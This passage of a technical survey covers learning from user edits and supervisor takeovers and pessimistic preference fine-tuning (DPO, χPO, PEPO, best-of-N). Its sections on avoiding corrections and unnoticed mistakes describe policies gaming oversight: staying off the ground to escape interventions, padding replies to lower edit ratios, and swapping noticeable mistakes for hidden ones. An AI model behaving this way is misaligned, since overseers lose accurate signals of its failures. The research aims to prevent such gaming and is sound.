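An edit may also depend on information missing from the model's input. *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) studies an AI tool that drafts medical notes from recorded appointments. Using records of 30,000 US appointments, it estimates that over 45 per cent of the notes clinicians edited contained at least one change that the model's input did not support. A clinician might, for example, add a test result that nobody mentioned during the appointment. A model that imitates such edits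 learns to make up test results. This is a form of confounding, because the log leaves out what the clinician knew.

Real edits of this kind are not public, so the researchers simulated some. Three small language models drafted summaries of 5,821 hospital stays, and GPT-5.5 edited each draft to match the summary that a clinician had written. Training on the edited drafts brought the models' summaries closer to the clinicians', but also made the models add more unsupported content. When the researchers reversed the unsupported edits and those that reflected personal taste before training, the models kept much of the improvement and stayed largely faithful to their input. A developer can filter edits this way only if the log stores the model's full input.

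### Three uses of an edit and their coverage requirements

Misra and colleagues prove a separate guarantee for each of their three ways of interpreting a user's edit. Let x be the request, y the old policy's reply, and y′ the user's edited version.

| Use of the edit | What the learner does | What the guarantee requires |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Makes y′ more likely in response to x | An old policy close to the ideal one, or users who often write the best reply |
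| Preference | Trains on y′ as preferred to y, using DPO | Logged pairs that cover every candidate policy |
| Cost | Predicts how much users will edit a reply, then trains the policy to lower that cost | Old replies that cover the ideal policy |

The cost is the edit distance, which counts the word pieces that the user inserted, deleted or replaced. The ideal policy is the one with the lowest average cost after paying a KL penalty for moving away from the old policy. Its probability for each reply is proportional to

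π_old(y | x) · exp(−c(x, y)/β)

where c is the average edit cost and β is the strength of the penalty. The formula gives zero probability to any reply that the old policy could never have written, so reply D is out of reach even if many users wrote it. Even if D was possible but extremely unlikely, the ideal policy may hardly ever write it.

The guarantees for imitation and preference training also make two assumptions about users. First, how often users change y into y′, compared with how often they change y′ into y, must match the ratio of the two replies' probabilities under the ideal policy. This implies that the edits follow the Bradley-Terry model, which DPO assumes. Second, whatever reply users start from, they must have at least some probability γ of turning it into the best one. Under these assumptions, editing moves the replies closer to the ideal:

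distance(edited replies, ideal policy) ≤ (1 − γ) · distance(old policy, ideal policy)

The distance here is total variation, which is 0 if two policies are identical and 1 if they have no replies in common. Suppose the old policy is 0.8 from the ideal. If γ is 0.5, the edited replies are within 0.4 of the ideal, but if γ is 0.05, they may still be 0.76 away. A learner that imitates the edits can't get closer to the ideal than the edits are, however long the log is.

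Preference training can in principle overcome this limit because it only requires edits to be improvements. Its theorem has no γ term, but it does have a coverage term, which is the ratio of a candidate's errors on pairs that include its own replies to its errors on the logged pairs. This ratio must be bounded for every candidate, which amounts to all-policy coverage, though Misra and colleagues note that pessimistic methods could avoid this requirement.

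The proof also treats the edited replies in the log as if users had drawn them from the ideal policy. This is true of users who rewrite every reply completely, but not of users who make small repairs. Measuring coverage with the logged pairs would fix this, but weak edits could then result in poor coverage. The theorem is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that preference training can work with weak editors.

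The cost method needs neither assumption about users. The number of records it requires grows with the ideal policy's coverage coefficient and the complexity of the cost model. It needs only this single-policy coverage because it is pessimistic, assigning each reply the highest cost predicted by any model consistent with the log. But it uses the edits only to learn how heavily users changed the old replies.

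### Strong and weak editors

Misra and colleagues tested imitation and preference training on two writing tasks adapted from *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024). An assistant with 8 billion parameters wrote summaries and emails, and a larger language model played the user. The user had hidden preferences that depended on the type of source text, such as bullet points for one type and a question-and-answer format for another. "Strong" users edited each reply to meet all the relevant preferences, while "weak" users applied only a random selection of them each time. For each kind of user, the logs contained 20,000 summaries for the first task and 10,000 emails for the second.

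The table shows edit cost divided by reply length, averaged over 200 new requests. All the test users were strong, so the column headings refer only to the users in the training log. The last column gives each method's largest shortfall from the best method in any of the four settings.

| Method | Summaries, strong | Summaries, weak | Emails, strong | Emails, weak | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
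| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| Preference training | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.87 |
| Both objectives together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| Choosing among the three trained policies during use | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.16 |

Imitation behaved as the theory predicts. On summaries, it cut the cost by almost half when it learned from strong users but barely helped when it learned from weak ones. With weak users, preference training did better than imitation on both tasks. But the theory doesn't explain why preference training with strong users did worse on summaries than no training. One reason may be that preference training tended to produce policies that repeated themselves until they reached the length limit. The researchers cut off long repetitions before measuring the cost, but this may not have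 removed the whole effect.

The method in the last row uses a bandit algorithm, which tries the three trained policies on new requests and increasingly uses the one whose replies need the least editing. The algorithm is optimistic, which suits a learner that sees the result of each trial. Its largest gap was 0.159, compared with 0.161 for training on both objectives at once, so training on both achieved most of the advantage over preference training alone without any new feedback. The results were similar when a different language model simulated the test user.

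This is only a partial test of the theory. The researchers did not run the cost method, the only one with a single-policy guarantee, because finding the highest plausible cost for each reply is impractical. The old assistant also always wrote its most likely reply, whereas the theorems assume it chose replies at random.

### When an edit only has to be an improvement

Tucker, Brantley and colleagues (2024), in *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback*, give a guarantee for users who may never write the best reply. Let R(y) be the quality of the assistant's reply, R(y′) that of the edited version and R(y*) that of the best possible reply. An edit is α-informative if

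R(y′) − R(y) ≥ α · [R(y*) − R(y)]

For example, if the assistant's reply is worth 0.4 and the best one is worth 1.0, an edit with α = 0.25 must produce a reply worth at least 0.55. When some edits fall short of this standard, Tucker and colleagues prove that

average shortfall from the best reply ≤ (average ranking loss + average shortfall of the edits) / α

The ranking loss measures how much two replies differ in quality when the learner ranks them in the wrong order. The learner always shows the reply it ranks highest, so whenever a user improves that reply, the edit reveals a ranking mistake. If the learner eventually stops making serious mistakes and the edits are reliable, its replies approach the best possible ones. When quality is a weighted sum of known features, the bound doesn't depend on the number of possible replies, because users find the better replies for the learner.

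This guarantee applies only while users keep editing the new policy's replies. With a fixed log, a learner could rank every logged pair correctly and still give the highest rank to a third reply that nobody has edited.

In the experiments, a better-trained language model simulated the user. It generated five replies and returned the worst one that was still better than the assistant's. GPT-4 rated the summaries of an assistant trained on these edits above those of its untrained version 67 per cent of the time. When the assistant was instead trained on choices between pairs of its own replies, the figure was 56 per cent. For a general-purpose assistant, the figures were 59 and 54 per cent. The results hardly changed when the simulated user could also make replies worse, even though over a third of the summary edits eventually did so.

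The comparison favours edits because every edit gave the learner text from a model that had already learned the task. But this is also the main advantage of edits in practice, because the person writing them often knows what a good reply looks like.

### Takeovers and compounding errors

When a robot learns by imitating demonstrations, a small mistake can put it in a situation that no demonstration covers, where it is likely to make more mistakes. Suppose a task has 100 steps and the robot has a 0.1 per cent chance of going wrong at each one. It will average 0.1 bad steps per attempt if it always recovers immediately, but about 5 if it never recovers from its first mistake. Without recovery, the number of bad steps grows roughly with the square of the task's length.

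Takeovers help because they show the robot what to do in situations its own mistakes lead to. But a robot that imitates only what people do after taking over may learn to recover from mistakes without learning to avoid them. If it drifts towards a wall and a person steers it away, it learns to steer away from walls but gets no example of how to avoid drifting towards them.

### What it means when nobody steps in

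Most steps in a robot's log have no takeover, and Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, try to learn from those steps too. In their model, people compare what they would do with what they *expect* the robot to do, because they have to decide before they see its action. The probability that they take over is

Φ(value of the person's own action − expected value of the robot's action − c)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability, and c is the effort of taking over. If the person's action is better by 1 and taking over costs no effort, the probability is 84 per cent. If c is 2, it is only 16 per cent. The absence of a takeover is therefore evidence that the robot's expected action was not *much* worse than the person's. It doesn't show that the action was the best one, or even that the person would have approved of it had they seen it coming.

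Korkmaz and Bıyık train the robot's policy together with a model of what the person expects. In one test, a robot arm tried to fit a block through a matching hole while a person supervised. After four rounds of three supervised attempts, it succeeded 80 per cent of the time, while other imitation methods improved little. In a study with ten people, the model predicted when a person would take control more accurately than a neural network trained on earlier takeovers. Most of the other evidence comes from simulations, where the simulated person followed the same takeover model, which probably helped the method.

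Real people seem to watch for longer before they take over. *Q-OIL* studied eight supervisors and found that the robot's actions just before a takeover were about as good, relative to the best available, as its actions at other times. The supervisors tended to take over when the robot had stopped making progress over several steps. With simulated supervisors who behaved this way, six learning methods ranked in the same order as with real users.

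This makes it risky to treat every uncorrected step as a good one. The mistake that made the robot stall may have come several steps before the takeover and gone uncorrected. *Q-OIL* also has to avoid the opposite error, because it gives the robot extra reward for the actions people take during a takeover. If that reward spread to earlier steps, the robot would learn to get into trouble so that someone would help. *Q-OIL* prevents this by keeping a second estimate of each situation's value that leaves out the extra reward.

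A lack of edits can also be hard to interpret. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues designed a system that infers a user's preferences, such as bullet points, and uses them to write later replies. If the user leaves a reply nearly unchanged, the system records the same preferences again. A language model asked to explain why there were so few edits would wrongly answer that the user had no preferences.

### Learning to avoid corrections

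If corrections are a sign of failure, it seems natural to train a policy to avoid them. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, show when this works. They describe a policy by d(s, a), how often it takes action a in situation s, giving less weight to later steps. If φ(s, a) is the probability that the supervisor then steps in, the policy's intervention rate is

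Σ over all s and a of d(s, a) · φ(s, a)

The possible values of d form a many-sided shape called a polytope. The intervention rate is a weighted sum of the entries of d, so the policies that minimise it lie on one face of the polytope. If the supervisor stops every action except the best one, that face is a single point, and a policy that avoids interventions must also do the task well. If the supervisor stops only one dangerous action, the face is very large and includes many useless policies.

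In one simulation, the supervisor stopped a lunar lander whenever it descended too fast near the ground. A policy trained only to avoid being stopped learned to stay away from the ground, which met the training objective without landing.

Pronovost and colleagues suggest adding a KL penalty for moving away from an earlier policy that already encodes some knowledge of the task. If the penalty is small, the learner picks a policy that avoids interventions and otherwise stays close to the earlier one. In a version of the lander task where the supervisor stopped any action that was clearly worse than the best one, the new method succeeded 99 per cent of the time and the original method 62 per cent. When the supervisor reacted 32 steps late, the new method still succeeded 99 per cent of the time, while the original almost always failed.

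They prove that the new policy will need no more interventions than the earlier one, but not that it will be better at the task. They also prove that any rule for choosing among policies that avoid interventions equally well will choose wrongly for some task. The method therefore depends on what the earlier policy knows. When they started from a policy that had itself learned only to avoid interventions, and that landed successfully almost half the time, further training hardly improved it. All the supervisors in these tests were simulated.

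A writing assistant could learn to avoid edits in a similar way. Misra and colleagues divide the edit distance by the length of the reply, so an assistant could lower this ratio by adding harmless text that users don't bother to delete. If a user abandons a reply and writes their own elsewhere, the log may record the abandoned reply as needing no edits.

### Mistakes that people don't notice

People can only correct the mistakes they notice. Suppose an old assistant and a new one each write 1,000 replies, and no reply has more than one mistake. Users notice a clumsy tone 80 per cent of the time but a wrong figure only 10 per cent of the time, and they correct every mistake they notice.

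| Mistake | Old assistant: actual | Old assistant: corrected | New assistant: actual | New assistant: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clumsy tone | 100 | 80 | 50 | 40 |
| Wrong figure | 100 | 10 | 200 | 20 |
| Total | 200 | 90 | 250 | 60 |

The new assistant makes a quarter more mistakes but receives a third fewer corrections. A longer log would give the same misleading result more precisely. Training a policy to reduce corrections makes the problem worse, because it rewards replacing a noticeable mistake with a hidden one.

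Missed mistakes would do less harm if people missed all kinds equally often. If users noticed half of each kind, for example, corrections would rise from 100 to 125, and the developer would see that the new assistant was worse. Pronovost and colleagues tested random misses like these. Even when the supervisor missed 99 per cent of the steps that should have triggered a stop, the lander trained with the KL penalty succeeded 95 per cent of the time. This is encouraging for supervisors who are briefly distracted, but it is little evidence about mistakes that are hard to see.

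A developer who knew how often users noticed each kind of mistake could correct for this by weighting. Each correction of tone would count as 1/0.8 = 1.25 mistakes and each correction of a figure as 1/0.1 = 10, which gives the right totals for both assistants. This is inverse-propensity weighting with the chance that users notice a mistake in place of the propensity, and it also fails when that chance is zero.

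The log of corrections doesn't contain these rates, but the developer could estimate them by having an expert check a random sample of uncorrected replies. Of the old assistant's 910 uncorrected replies, 90 have a wrong figure, so a sample of 100 would probably include about ten of them. The expert may also miss some mistakes, which would make the estimates less accurate.

A robot can also ask for help instead of waiting for someone to notice a problem. *Physical AI* describes ThriftyDAgger, a system that asks for help when a situation looks unfamiliar or when it estimates that the robot will probably fail. This relies less on the supervisor's attention but more on the robot's own estimates, so a robot that is wrongly confident will not ask for help.

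## Does staying close to the reference model make preference fine-tuning cautious enough?

Preference fine-tuning of language models has a built-in safeguard, a KL penalty that grows as the new policy moves away from the reference model. If the reference model also generated the logged responses, a policy that stays close to it should stay close to the data. How much this protects the learner depends on how the penalty measures distance.

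### What the KL penalty produces

For a given prompt x, the learner maximises the average fitted reward r̂ minus β times the KL divergence. Giving response y slightly more probability earns r̂(x, y) and costs β · (log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + 1). At the optimum this net gain must be the same for every response, since otherwise the learner could do better by moving probability from one to another. Solving for π gives

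π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r̂(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Each increase of β in a response's reward multiplies its odds against any other response by e, or about 2.7.

DPO uses the same formula backwards. Taking logarithms gives

r̂(x, y) = β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

Nobody can calculate Z(x), which is a sum over all possible texts, but it is the same for both responses in a pair and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between their rewards. The learner can therefore fit the policy directly by minimising the sum, over logged pairs with preferred response y₊ and rejected response y₋, of

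−log σ( β log(π(y₊ | x)/π_ref(y₊ | x)) − β log(π(y₋ | x)/π_ref(y₋ | x)) )

where σ is the logistic function. Suppose β is 0.1 and the new policy doubles the probability of y₊ and halves that of y₋. The loss treats this as a prediction that people prefer y₊ only 53 per cent of the time. To predict 90 per cent, the policy must raise the ratio of the two probabilities by a factor of 9¹⁰, or 3.5 billion. For two responses of 200 tokens each, that takes a change of about 5.6 per cent per token.

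The penalty for moving away from the reference model may not restrain DPO at all where logged comparisons are sparse. If people compared two responses only once, and no other comparison constrains the probabilities of those responses, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the probabilities widens. It never reaches a minimum, whatever the value of β, which sets the penalty's strength.

### Reply C under two penalties

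The chi-squared divergence is a stricter measure of distance. Apart from a constant and a factor of two, it equals the coverage coefficient C(π), the average importance weight under the new policy. A learner that uses it maximises

average of r̂ − β · C(π)

and the solution is π_ref(y | x) · max(0, (r̂(x, y) − λ)/(2β)), where λ makes the probabilities sum to 1. A response's probability now grows in proportion to its reward above λ, whereas under the KL penalty it grows exponentially.

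The table applies both penalties to the three-reply example, with the old assistant as the reference model and the logged acceptance rates as rewards.

| Policy | Reply A | Reply B | Reply C | True acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old assistant | 90% | 9.6% | 0.4% | 70.4% |
| KL penalty, β = 0.05 | 32% | 9% | 58% | 53.0% |
| Chi-squared penalty, β = 0.05 | 85% | 14% | 1.6% | 70.2% |
| KL penalty, β = 0.2 | 86% | 12% | 1.7% | 70.1% |

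With β at 0.05, the KL penalty for a policy that always uses C is 0.05 · log 250, or 0.28, slightly less than C's apparent advantage of 0.30 over A. The chi-squared penalty is 0.05 · 250, or 12.5, which is too large for any acceptance rate to offset.

This comparison is unfair because the same β doesn't make different penalties equally strong. In the last row, a KL penalty with β at 0.2 also keeps C below 2 per cent. The example therefore doesn't show that the KL penalty is the wrong kind of penalty, since a developer could have set it too low.

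Huang and colleagues give general bounds on how much the probability of any response can rise. If rewards run from 0 to R, the KL-penalised policy can multiply a response's probability by as much as exp(R/β), and the chi-squared-penalised policy by at most about 1 + R/β. With R = 1 and β = 0.05, these limits are about 485 million and 21.

### Which penalty is a confidence bound?

Let ε² be the reward model's mean squared error on responses from the logging policy. For a new policy π, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

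error in the estimated value of π ≤ √(C(π) · ε²)

The earlier reward model, which was wrong only about C, had a mean squared error of 0.00144 on the old assistant's replies. For the policy "always C", the bound is √(250 · 0.00144) = 0.60, which is exactly how much the model overestimates C.

The KL divergence can't replace C(π) in this inequality. Suppose the reference model writes some response once in a million times, and the reward model overrates it by 1 but makes no other mistakes. The mean squared error is 0.000001. A policy that always writes this response has a KL divergence of only 13.8. Using that in place of C(π) would give a bound of 0.004, when the real error is 1.

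A little algebra turns the valid bound into a penalty. For any β, √(C(π) · ε²) is at most β · C(π) + ε²/(4β), so

true value of π ≥ estimated value − β · C(π) − ε²/(4β)

The last term is the same for every policy, so maximising the estimated value minus β · C(π) maximises a lower bound on the true value, as in other pessimistic methods. With preference data, Huang and colleagues apply this argument to differences in reward.

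### An example that no KL penalty can handle

Huang and colleagues construct a problem in which no β makes the KL penalty work well enough. For one prompt, the reference model can write four responses, and n is the number of logged comparisons.

| Response | Reference probability | True reward | Reward under a rival model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Rare, good | 1/(2n) | 1 | 0 |
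| Rare, bad | 1/(2n) | 0 | 1 |
| Common, bad | (n − 2)/(2n) | 0 | 0 |

The learner is given two reward columns, one of which is correct. In about 13 per cent of logs neither rare response appears, so both columns fit equally well, and in the worst case the learner picks the wrong one. It then cannot find the good rare response, but it could still earn a reward of 1/2 by always giving the safe response, which has a coverage coefficient of only 2.

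When β is 1/(2 log n), the KL-penalised policy gives the safe response and the rare bad one the same probability, just under a half each. With 1,000 comparisons, this β is 0.072, and any smaller β is worse. The policy also lowers the probability of both responses that people compared and moves it to one they never saw. Developers have noticed that DPO often lowers the probability of both preferred and rejected responses, and the example suggests one way this can happen.

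A larger β solves the problem for this prompt. At 0.145, the policy gives the safe response 94 per cent of the time. Huang and colleagues therefore add a second, equally common prompt, for which the learner has to use the same β. Here the safe response is better than the rest by only log 2/(2 log n), or 0.05 for 1,000 comparisons. With a β of 0.072 or more, the policy gives the better response to this prompt at most two-thirds of the time, because the difference is so small relative to β.

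The next table shows how much reward each method loses on these unlucky logs, compared with always giving the safe response, when β is set to the best value for each penalty.

| Comparisons | KL penalty | Chi-squared penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.025 | 0.0027 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0057 | 0.000005 |

A thousand times as much data reduces the loss by a factor of about four under the KL penalty and about 500 under the chi-squared penalty. Huang and colleagues prove that the loss under the KL penalty can't shrink faster than 1/log n in this problem.

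The construction is artificial because it needs a wrongly broken tie and a second prompt whose reward gap depends on the size of the log. But it shows that tuning β does not always solve the problem. A KL penalty strong enough to keep the policy away from responses without data may also stop it from using small differences that the data do support.

### Changing one line of DPO

Huang and colleagues build the stricter penalty into DPO with an algorithm called χPO. Let z be a response's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the reference model. DPO takes β log z as the response's implied reward, and χPO replaces this with

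β · (z + log z)

The rest of the loss is the same, except that χPO also limits the difference between the two implied rewards. The z term comes from the chi-squared penalty. χPO keeps the logarithm because a chi-squared penalty alone can reduce a response's probability to exactly zero, and the learner could then no longer work out the reward from the policy. Suppose β is 0.05 and one response's probability stays the same. A response whose reward is 1 higher becomes 485 million times as likely under DPO's formula and about 18 times as likely under χPO's.

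The algorithm has a single-policy guarantee. With high probability, its shortfall from any comparison policy π* is at most a constant times

V · e^(2R) · √( C(π*) · log(|Π|/δ) / n )

Here |Π| is the number of candidate policies, V is the largest difference between two implied rewards, and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. DPO's corresponding bound depends on the worst coverage coefficient among the candidates.

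The guarantee assumes that the reference model generated the logged responses, that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, and that the candidates include the best policy under the combined penalty. The factor e^(2R) also grows quickly, from about 7 when R is 1 to about 22,000 when R is 5, because comparisons give little information about the size of a difference when one response nearly always wins. The right β depends on C(π*), which the developer doesn't know. Without it, the bound grows with C(π*) instead of its square root, so a policy with a coverage coefficient of 100 needs 100 times as many comparisons for the same guarantee as it would with the right β. And since coverage coefficients grow so quickly with the length of the text, the good policies that the guarantee covers may all be close to the reference model.

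Huang and colleagues prove that a single-policy guarantee is impossible if preferences can be circular. Any learner must then sometimes fail by a fixed amount, however long the log is, even when only two preference models are possible. Showing that nothing beats a policy requires data on the responses that might beat it. An iterative version of χPO has a guarantee under a stronger coverage condition.

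They tested χPO on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit summaries, using a 1-billion-parameter reference model and about 93,000 comparisons. GPT-4o judged the trained models' summaries of 512 posts against those already in the dataset. The table gives the win rates, averaged over three training runs, with standard errors.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3 | 55.8 ± 2.1 |
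| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6 | 50.3 ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6 | 38.0 ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6 | 14.7 ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3 | 3.4 ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 0.5 ± 0.2 |

The two methods did about equally well at the usual setting for DPO (first row). The advantage of χPO is that it tolerates bad settings, which matters because a developer working from a fixed log can't easily tell which settings are bad.

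The comparison somewhat favors χPO. As in the three-reply example, the same β gives χPO a stronger penalty, and its policies stayed closer to the reference model. The researchers also tuned two extra parameters for χPO. In five of the six settings they used a milder penalty, with z raised to the power of a quarter, because large ratios can make training unstable. Their proof method also gives this version a guarantee, but a weaker one. The experiment is therefore better evidence for penalties stricter than KL than for the chi-squared penalty in particular.

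### Adding a supervised loss

Another approach keeps the KL penalty and makes the *reward model* pessimistic. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) proposes choosing the policy that does best against a hostile reward model:

maximise over π: the minimum over r of { η · [V(π, r) − V(π_base, r) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)] + L(r) }

V(π, r) is the policy's average reward under the reward model r, and L(r) measures how badly r fits the logged preferences. The hostile model is chosen to give the policy a low value, but contradicting the log raises L(r). It can therefore give low rewards to responses that people never compared, while the logged preferences limit how much it can lower the others. The baseline policy π_base is necessary because preferences identify only differences in reward. Without it, the hostile model could lower every reward by the same amount and fit the preferences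 equally well.

Solving this problem directly is hard for a language model. The method therefore swaps the order, finding the best policy for each reward model first and then the worst reward model. For a given r, the best policy's penalised value is the average of β log Z(x). If we subtract the baseline's reward, written in terms of the policy as in DPO, the log Z(x) terms cancel. The learner then minimises

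DPO loss − ηβ · average of log π(y | x) over the baseline's responses

The second term is ordinary supervised training on the baseline's responses. Developers usually use the preferred responses in the log for this, so the method adds only one term and needs no new data.

*Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (Cen, Mei and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar term, which makes the learner pessimistic when the log is fixed. Reversing the term's sign makes the learner optimistic, which suits a system that can collect feedback on new responses.

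The original problem has a single-policy guarantee for general classes of reward models. According to Huang and colleagues, the simple loss has the same guarantee only if the class is convex, meaning that the average of any two reward models in the class is also in the class. Weighted sums of fixed features form a convex class, but neural networks generally don't, because averaging the outputs of two networks doesn't usually give the output of another network of the same size.

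In the four-response example, when neither rare response is in the log, the two reward models fit equally well and give their best policies the same value. The supervised term can't separate them either, because the reference model gives both rare responses the same probability. The learner may therefore pick the wrong model and overuse the bad response, just as plain DPO would. A convex class would also contain the average of the two models, which gives each rare response a reward of 1/2, the same as the safe one, so the learner would have no reason to prefer a response without data. Solving the original, harder problem also avoids this mistake, because a policy that relied on either rare response would do badly under one of the two models.

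Huang and colleagues prove that the loss from "DPO plus supervised loss" may also shrink no faster than 1/log n. This is a worst case for a class of only two reward models. The problem may be less serious in practice because a large network can often approximate the average of two other networks, but then the protection depends on an approximation that nobody has verified.

### Wrong labels and long answers

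A pessimistic learner relies on the part of the log that covers a response well, but the labels there may be wrong. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously*, add two further corrections to DPO plus supervised loss. One subtracts a small amount of reward for each token, to discourage needlessly long answers. The other gives each comparison its own penalised error term, which limits how strongly any one label can influence the policy. At the setting they chose, a label's influence stops growing once the model gives the recorded winner less than a 30 per cent chance of winning.

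The bound they prove shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors, if total label error grows no faster than log n. It also requires a convex class of reward models. They tested the method on a dataset of about 7,000 comparisons and measured how often the trained model beat a version of GPT-4, after correcting for length.

| Training method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| All three corrections | 7.61% |
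| Length penalty only | 7.30% |
| Label-error correction only | 7.04% |
| Plain DPO | 6.29% |
| Pessimism only | 5.50% |
| Reference model | 4.92% |

Pessimism alone did worse than plain DPO. The full method did best, but Chen and colleagues did not test the length penalty and the label correction together without pessimism, so the pessimistic term may have contributed nothing. The differences are small, and the table has no standard errors, so the result is weak evidence for or against pessimism. It does suggest that with a small log, label errors and a bias towards length may matter at least as much as coverage.

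*Square χPO* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) changes χPO's loss to limit the effect of wrong labels. The usual logarithmic loss has no upper limit. It is 4.6 when the model gives the recorded winner a 1 per cent chance, and 9.2 at 0.01 per cent. Square χPO instead uses the squared difference between the predicted probability and the label, which can never exceed 1, so a few wrong labels can't dominate training. Zhou, Wu and colleagues prove that this keeps the single-policy guarantee when some labels are flipped at random, including deliberate flips that protect the privacy of the people who gave the feedback.

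### When another model wrote the log

Developers often fine-tune a small model on responses from larger ones. UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, contains responses from many models, including GPT-4, whose probabilities are not public. When the responses come from other models, keeping the policy close to the reference model does not ensure that it stays close to the data.

Suppose the log in the three-reply example is unchanged, but the developer trains a different assistant, which uses A for 60 per cent of requests, B for 10 per cent and C for 30 per cent. C looks well covered when measured against this reference model. With the chi-squared penalty and β at 0.05, training now produces a policy that uses C for 92 per cent of requests, and the true acceptance rate is 43 per cent. This happens because the penalty, though as strict as before, measures distance from the reference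 model rather than from the policy that produced the log.

Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, propose PEPO, a method that doesn't need the logging policy's probabilities. It splits the comparisons into equal parts and trains a DPO-style policy on each. The final policy bases each response's probability on the lowest probability that any of these policies gives it, so it rarely writes a response unless all of them support it. In the theoretical version, training also shifts each prediction by an amount that depends on how often people compared the two responses, which is roughly the same as adding two losses to a response's record. Four wins out of four then count as four out of six, or 67 per cent, while 72 out of 96 drops only from 75 to 73 per cent.

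Barla and colleagues prove a single-policy guarantee, but only for a finite list of prompts and responses. The required number of comparisons grows with the number of prompts and the square of the number of possible responses, so it is too large to be useful for free text. Proving a guarantee for general classes of policies with an unknown logging policy remains an open problem.

In experiments on UltraFeedback, DPO's win rate against the initial model rose for a few passes through the data and then fell, while PEPO's levelled off. Using DPO's loss on held-out comparisons to decide when to stop training gave a worse model than the best one DPO reached. The next table compares the three cautious methods, each at its best stopping point.

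| Initial model | PEPO | χPO | DPO plus supervised loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 76.1 ± 1.5 | 70.7 ± 1.6 | 69.7 ± 1.6 |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 87.2 ± 1.2 | 82.8 ± 1.3 | 72.4 ± 1.6 |

These gaps are large enough to take seriously, but they don't directly test the theorem, since the main experiments only approximate PEPO's exact policy. Sampling from the exact policy is slow because it involves drawing whole responses and rejecting many of them, especially when the policies disagree. The researchers instead took the minimum one token at a time. PEPO also produces a sampling procedure rather than a single trained model, so it suits the last stage of training better than an earlier one.

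Barla and colleagues argue that both rival methods lose their guarantees on such data. This is clear for χPO, whose penalty treats the reference model's probabilities as the log's. It seems less clear for the supervised term, which needs only examples of the preferred responses, and the log contains those regardless of what produced them. Barla and colleagues also point out that Cen and colleagues' bound for a fixed log includes a term that amounts to all-policy coverage, so pessimism in the objective does not always give a single-policy guarantee.

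### Pessimism when choosing among samples

Best-of-N sampling can exploit a reward model's mistakes, just as training can. In the three-reply example, suppose the developer draws N replies from the old assistant and picks the one with the highest logged acceptance rate. The developer will then pick C whenever it is among the N replies.

| N | Chance of returning C | True acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
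| 1 | 0.4% | 70.4% |
| 13 | 5% | 72.0% |
| 100 | 33% | 63.4% |
| 1,000 | 98% | 40.6% |

At first, more samples help because they make B more likely to appear. After 13 samples, the growing risk of C outweighs this benefit. The scores keep rising, so the developer can't use them to find the turning point.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyse this trade-off. Ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor, the shortfall from a good policy π* is at most

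R · C(π*)/N + √(N · ε²)

where ε² is again the reward model's mean squared error on the reference model's responses. The first term is the risk of not drawing a good enough response, and the second is the risk of picking one that the reward model overrates. Even with the best N, the shortfall may shrink only in proportion to ε^(2/3). Halving the reward model's error then reduces it by 37 per cent. The best possible method would reduce it by half.

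Their alternative applies the chi-squared penalty during sampling. It draws N responses and finds the threshold λ at which max(0, r̂ − λ)/β averages 1. It then goes through a batch of responses, accepts each with probability proportional to its score above λ, and returns the first one it accepts. A larger N makes the sampling more exact but not greedier, because β alone controls the caution. For a well-chosen β, the shortfall is at most a constant times √(C(π*) · ε²), and no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Simulating a KL penalty by the same kind of sampling could take on the order of exp(R/β) draws, whereas this method needs about R/β, apart from a logarithmic factor.

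With β at 0.05, the procedure returns C about 2.7 per cent of the time in the example, and users accept 70.1 per cent of its replies however large N is. Its penalty for poor coverage is half the size of the one used above, so it returns C slightly more often. But no value of β raises the acceptance rate above the old assistant's 70.4 per cent. A developer who knew to draw exactly 13 replies would do better with ordinary best-of-N sampling. The pessimistic method protects developers who don't know the right number from the harm of drawing too many.

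Huang, Block and colleagues compared the two methods on school mathematics (GSM8K), mathematics and chemistry questions from the general-knowledge test MMLU, and harder mathematics problems (MATH). The table shows the percentage improvement in accuracy over Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, for four reward models. Each cell lists the pessimistic method first, then best-of-8,192.

| Task | OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | Gemma (2 billion) | Llama (3 billion) | ARMO (7 billion) |
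|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.9 / −5.6 | 5.6 / 4.1 | 12.0 / 12.1 | 12.4 / 13.1 |
| MMLU | −0.7 / −5.6 | 14.3 / 7.6 | 24.5 / 25.4 | 21.1 / 16.2 |
| MATH | 3.4 / 3.3 | 18.4 / 15.4 | 41.5 / 41.7 | 26.7 / 21.7 |

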